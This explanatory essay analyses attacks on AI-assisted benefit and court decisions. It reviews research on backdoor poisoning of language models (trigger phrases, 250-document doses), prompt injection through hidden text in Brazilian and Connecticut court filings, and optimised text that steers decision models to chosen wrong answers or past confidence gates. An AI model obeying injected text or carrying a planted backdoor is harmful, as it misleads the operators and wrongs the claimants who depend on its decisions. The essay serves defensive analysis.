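Rival groups can reduce each other's success. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success rate fell from almost 100 per cent when it acted alone to nearly 25 per cent when another group acted at the same time. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, derive limits on success that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others. People may also leave the effort to others, a problem that *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces through earlier research on collective action. For example, a benefit claimant who delays or alters her claim to help future applicants may gain nothing from it herself.

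### Why 250 documents is no guide to benefit tables

Research on poisoning has shifted in recent years to language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text from the public web. Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, but for a large model that share is an unrealistic amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

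Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

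Souly and colleagues planted only simple behaviours and did not test whether the backdoors from early training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Newer results suggest that both limits matter:

- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a more complex behaviour appeared on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts after 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. A dose ten times the larger one raised this to 20 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run.
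- In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted public comments shifted models towards a favoured answer. After later training, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the shift and the largest, at up to 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15 per cent.
- *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) finds that clean data can dilute a small dose in fine-tuning. With 500 poisoned examples, adding enough clean ones weakened the effect, but with 1,500 it persisted among 400,000 clean examples.

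Fine-tuning sets can be small, which makes them easier to poison. In *PoisonForge* (2026), attacks using ten bad examples, or 1 per cent of the set, succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time on average across 12 models. The poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the originals on standard tests of ability, so those tests would not have revealed the attack.

These numbers may not apply to a table of benefit claims. Someone who writes for the web can invent a trigger that no genuine document contains, so ξ is zero in the formula for planting a signal, and even a tiny group can succeed. Inventing a new trigger is harder in a table. If the hypothetical agency recorded each of its three features as one of ten values, there would be 1,000 possible combinations. With 100,000 past claims, an average of 100 genuine claims would share each combination, and the poisoned claims would have to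 outweigh them.

An attacker who poisons a document also writes the response that the model is supposed to learn, whereas a claimant writes only her part of the record and the agency supplies the label. Filing 250 claims would cost a ring just 750 at the earlier price. That expense would not stop the ring, but an accurate investigation of the claims would.

A real agency's table may have hundreds of features, and most combinations of that many values occur only once. In this respect, such a table is more like text than the invented table is, and a few poisoned records might be enough to plant a rare pattern in a flexible model. An applicant could then supply the pattern, but she would still need the agency to record her claims as honest.

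## What changes when a language model reads the case file

A claimant who wants to plant a rare pattern in a table of claims has to build it from the fields on the form, but a free-text box gives her far more options. Suppose the invented agency asks claimants to explain any gap between their stated income and other records, and a language model judges whether each explanation accounts for the gap. The false claimant who scored 0.73 might then get paid by writing a convincing paragraph.

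An adversarial claimant writes every word of her explanation, so she can try to persuade the model instead of looking for a feasible combination of values. This makes the adversary harder to define, because honest claimants also write to persuade, often with the same AI writing tools, and every claimant has a right to argue her case.

### Why prompt injection has no complete cure

The most direct way to mislead such a model is prompt injection, which means placing text in the material it reads so that it follows the writer's instructions instead of its operator's. Security engineers often compare this with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is almost 30 years old.

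If a website pastes a user's surname directly into a database command, an attacker can type part of a command instead of a surname, and the database will carry it out. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer gives the database a complete command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately, so the database never treats it as a command, whatever it contains.

Developers can't give a language model an equivalent gap. They join their own instructions and the claimant's text into a single prompt, and the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all of it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. Developers can mark the claimant's text as data, or train the model to give priority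 to the operator's instructions. These measures make attacks harder, but the model still has no built-in way to separate instructions from data. Blocking known phrases is even less effective, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant whose powers an outsider can trick it into using. He says designers should limit those powers with ordinary software, and not use a language model at all where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This would be strict for a benefits office. A claimant can add documents to her claim but can't approve it, so a model that has read her explanation couldn't approve it either.

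A looser limit caps how far the model's judgement can move the score. Suppose the false claimant persuades the model completely, and the agency resets her income mismatch from 0.6 to 0. Under the original formula, her score falls by 0.18, to 0.55, and the claim still goes to review. She would also have to file at a normal hour to get below 0.5. Under the retrained formula, which puts 80 per cent of the weight on income mismatch, her score falls from 0.62 to 0.14, and the agency pays her.

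### Hidden text in court filings

Courts have already faced such attempts. Brazil's labour courts use a tool called Galileu, which reads filings and case data to help produce decisions. TRT-4 (2025), the regional labour court that developed Galileu, presented it to judges and staff in March 2025, citing the backlog of undecided claims as one reason for the tool. An inventory on the website of TRT-14, another regional labour court, lists 26 AI projects across these courts. Fourteen are generative, and judicial drafts are among the main purposes.

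In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas fined two lawyers 10 per cent of the amount in dispute, about US$16,000, and referred them to the bar over a petition containing white-on-white text addressed to AI systems. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* reports that the software Galileu flagged the passage before the model processed it. AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026) reprints an account from the court that built Galileu, which also credits the software with finding the text. OAB-MT, a state bar association, says the court found the text while analysing the file. It adds that the court still granted part of the claim because the employer had not responded.

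Smith (2026) reports in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* that the text asked the AI to contest the petition only superficially. Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the lawyers may have meant the text for the employer's software, although most reports describe it as aimed at the court. Smith also thinks the other side's lawyers are more likely than a judge to put a party's documents through AI.

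Other Brazilian cases followed within weeks. OECD's *Lawyers Use Prompt Injection to Manipulate Judicial AI Systems in Brazil* (2026) describes hidden commands aimed at AI tools in the state court of Minas Gerais, which led to sanctions and investigations. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) describes an attempt in Salvador that Galileu detected. Both summaries are brief and machine-written, so they are weak evidence for the details. However, the Minas Gerais courts took the problem seriously enough to alert their judges to hidden prompts as a new form of bad-faith litigation, in CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026).

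In Connecticut, a man representing himself in a dispute over health records put tiny white text in a motion, telling any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court did not use AI to review filings. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* reports that a court worker noticed odd spacing on the page. The man said he had been auditing the court to find out whether it used AI. His argument resembles Albert and colleagues' defence of attacks that expose hidden systems.

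The judge rejected this. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*, he held in August 2026 that the attempt was wrong whether or not it worked, because it used a channel the other side could not see or answer. The man had repeated the tactic after a warning and lost the right to file electronically.

These cases are on record because somebody noticed the hidden text, so the number of unnoticed attempts is unknown. The method is also crude, since hidden text gives a screening program something definite to look for. Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) advises Brazil's courts to treat every filing as untrusted and to record the size, colour and position of its text before any model reads it. It says a separate program should send the model only what a person would normally see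 on the page, and should set aside and log the rest, since hidden text may be evidence of attempted manipulation.

### Choosing the wrong answer in advance

Such screening does nothing about visible text. Two studies from late 2026 tested how far visible text can shift the output of decision models, which pick one answer from a fixed list and give a probability for each option. The operator sets the list, so an attacker can't make the model write anything improper. Sellers present this as a safety feature, but a wrong answer from the list can do just as much harm.

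*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary who controls one field of a record, such as the text of a complaint. She can add to that field but cannot alter the rest of the record, the question or the list of answers. She wants the model to give one particular wrong answer, chosen in advance. She sees the model's answer and probabilities after each attempt, and pays for each query.

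The researchers took 240 records from 16 tasks, such as sending a complaint to the right team, classifying a contract clause or deciding whether a password found in computer code was real. They treated every wrong answer to every record as a separate target, which gave 990 targets for each of seven models. For each target, a program wrote candidate additions, used the returned probabilities to see which helped, and refined those within a limit of 256 queries. The table counts only attacks on records the model had answered correctly. The last column gives the share of those records on which separate attacks could produce every wrong answer.

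| Model | Correct without attack | Chosen wrong answer obtained | Every wrong answer obtainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 31.6% | 20.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| clef | 95.4% | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 78.9% | 58.5% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The median successful attack took 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model, and cost at most about two US cents. Accuracy was a poor predictor of resistance to attack. The models clef and gpt-6-luna were almost equally accurate on untouched records, but attackers got the answer they wanted 19 percentage points more often from gpt-6-luna.

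Attack success also depended on the type of question. In three tasks where the text determined the answer, such as which team should handle a complaint, attacks on both versions of Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, succeeded on only 3 to 9 per cent of targets. When the task was to pick which file a software repair had changed, attacks on all seven models succeeded at least 83 per cent of the time. Birur and colleagues suggest that added text works best when it contradicts nothing in the record. If so, a benefits agency could more safely ask a model what rent a tenancy agreement states than whether a claimant's explanation is plausible.

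### Bad arguments work almost as well as commands

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), first released in September, compared twelve kinds of attack on Jev 1.13 across 862 questions. Some reworded or reordered the input, while others gave the model orders or argued for a wrong answer. Because an edit can change the right answer, the researchers used other language models to discard edits that did. They attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly, and sent the unchanged questions again to measure how often its answers varied by chance.

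The attacks turned 46.3 per cent of correct decisions into wrong ones, while only 0.17 per cent of answers were wrong when identical inputs were repeated. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 8.0 per cent of decisions and replacing words with synonyms changed 9.1 per cent, so Jev was fairly stable under honest differences in wording. A direct command changed 92.0 per cent of decisions, and a flawed argument with no command changed 77.2 per cent.

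Even a perfect equivalent of the parameterised query would not stop that argument. It would prevent the model from obeying the claimant's text, but the agency wants the model to consider her reasons, and the same text can contain both good and bad ones. Birur and colleagues similarly found that about half of the successful additions against the two Jev versions and gpt-6-luna contained no instruction. A false statement that someone had already decided the case was often more effective than an order. On gpt-6-luna, one fixed command succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time, and adding a claim of prior approval raised this to 68.2 per cent.

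Jev resisted almost all the fixed commands in the first study but gave way to 92 per cent of the commands in the second, probably because Hu and colleagues let their program revise each command until it worked or the program ran out of attempts. An agency that tests its model with one well-known phrase could therefore wrongly conclude that the model is nearly immune.

The 46.3 per cent figure depends on how accurately the researchers judged which edits left the right answer unchanged. When a different language model checked a small sample of the successful attacks, it agreed with the reviewing models in only 65 to 75 per cent of cases. Counting every discarded edit as a failed attack lowers the overall rate to 32.3 per cent. Also, 586 of the 862 reference answers were answers that Jev itself had given consistently, although a panel of other models agreed with nearly all of them. These problems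 make the overall rate uncertain, but they are too small to explain the gap between 77 per cent for a bad argument and 8 per cent for a paraphrase.

### How much of this an applicant could do

Neither study tested a tax, benefit or visa decision, and most of the tasks were commercial. The attackers could also see the model's probabilities and retry immediately for a fraction of a cent, whereas a claimant usually sees only a decision and has to file a new claim for each attempt.

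The attacks were much weaker without repeated attempts. In a sample of 465 question-method pairs, the full search changed 43.2 per cent of decisions. The first text proposed by Hu and colleagues' program changed 13.1 per cent, which could still be enough for a fraud ring.

An attacker may also be able to practise outside the agency's system. An agency usually trains its own tabular model, which outsiders can't buy, but it may rent a language model that anyone can pay to query. When Hu and colleagues sent the texts they had refined against Jev to eight other models, the texts changed 34.0 to 51.7 per cent of those models' correct decisions. But the texts that Birur and colleagues refined against gpt-6-luna through one interface succeeded only 28.0 per cent of the time when replayed through another.

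A claimant who rehearsed on the agency's model would still have to guess the question the agency gives the model and the list of possible answers. Keeping those details confidential therefore offers some protection, and they are less useful to an honest claimant than the agency's reasons. But the agency should assume that a patient attacker will submit a text prepared in advance, so limits on repeated claims would protect it less than they do with a tabular model.

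### When the confidence gate becomes a target

Many organisations that use decision models rely on a confidence gate. They act on the model's answer automatically if its confidence is above a set level, and send the rest to a person. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and an attacker can make it confident in a wrong answer.

Hu and colleagues tested a confidence threshold of 0.8 on cases that Jev had decided correctly with at least that confidence. Answers below the threshold went to a person for review. Without an attack, 99.4 per cent of answers stayed above the threshold, and all of those were correct. Under attack, only 58.7 per cent stayed above it, and 23.5 per cent of those were wrong, so about 14 per cent of attacked cases ended in a wrong decision that nobody reviewed. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the share of wrong answers among unreviewed decisions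 to 7.9 per cent, but only 37.7 per cent of attacked cases were then decided without review.

The gate protects some models much better than others. Birur and colleagues used a gate of 0.85 and found that attackers could get a wrong answer past it on 0.3 to 4.9 per cent of confident decisions in four of their seven models, about 20 per cent in two others, and almost 90 per cent in GLiNER2.5. These results may overstate the gate's protection, because the search stopped as soon as it had the wrong answer and did not try to make the model more confident in it.

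In the study by Hu and colleagues, the other 41.3 per cent of attacked cases fell below the gate and needed human review. They treat forcing such reviews as a separate goal for an attacker, called review load. Suppose the invented agency receives 1,000 claims a day that its model would normally settle with confidence, and its staff can review 50. The figures for Jev would be as follows.

1. Without attacks, about six claims a day fall below the gate.
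2. A ring then files 200 of the 1,000 claims with misleading text. About 83 of these fall below the gate, along with five of the others, for a total of 88.
3. The queue grows by 38 claims a day. After ten days it holds 380, more than a week's work.
4. Meanwhile, the agency carries out about 28 wrong decisions a day.

The ring can cause this delay without intending to. It profits from the 28 wrong decisions, while honest people whose claims need a person wait behind its failed attempts. Someone who wanted to disrupt the agency could create the same queue without getting a single false claim paid. In tests by Birur and colleagues, even failed attacks pushed 66 to 91 per cent of the confident decisions they targeted below the gate. A stricter gate, the obvious response to the 28 wrong decisions, would make the queue longer.

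### What a human reviewer can catch

A hidden instruction doesn't affect a caseworker who reads the original document, and she may notice a visible one. The Connecticut judge denied the motion after reading a printed copy. Birur and colleagues' additions openly state the desired answer, so most caseworkers would probably find them odd. A flawed argument is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary weak explanation, and a tired reviewer might accept it. Neither study tested human reviewers, so these results don't show how often they would accept such an argument.

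Reviewers lose much of this advantage if they work from a model's summary. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça warns that a summary can look impartial and still reflect an instruction hidden in a filing. It considers human review central but insufficient, because review may become a formality when volumes are high and reviewers can't see which passages an answer rests on. This is an official judgement rather than a measurement, but the queue in the example shows how pressure on reviewers could arise. The council suggests limiting summaries to set fields, such as the main facts, the requests and the disputed points, preferably with a supporting page reference for each. A reviewer can then check a doubtful point without rereading the whole file. Hiding the model's verdict from reviewers, as DWP does with its score, would also make them judge an explanation for themselves.

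Reviewing low-confidence cases also misses the 28 wrong decisions a day that pass the gate. In the example, the agency carries out about 912 decisions a day without review, and roughly 3 per cent of them are wrong. If staff used 20 of their 50 daily reviews to check a random sample of those decisions, they would find about three wrong ones in a five-day week, provided they recognised the errors. That would be enough to reveal the problem but not to stop it, and the queue would grow by 58 claims a day instead of 38.

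Using a second model as the reviewer is cheaper, but its mistakes may overlap with the first one's. Birur and colleagues' study included 641 targets on records that all seven models answered correctly before the attack. Attacks succeeded against all seven models on 72 of these targets, and at least one model failed on every target. However, the attackers wrote a separate text for each model, and a single text that fools two models may be harder to find.

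A reviewer who finds misleading text must also decide what to do about the person who sent it. A workable test, suggested by the Connecticut ruling, is whether the applicant hid the text from human readers. Hiding it is a reason to investigate, but the agency should first ask who wrote the document, since the applicant may have copied a template or relied on an adviser. A visible but false statement that an official has already approved the claim is an ordinary false statement. A visible bad argument is neither concealment nor a false statement, so if the model accepts it, the agency should correct the decision without treating the applicant as an attacker.
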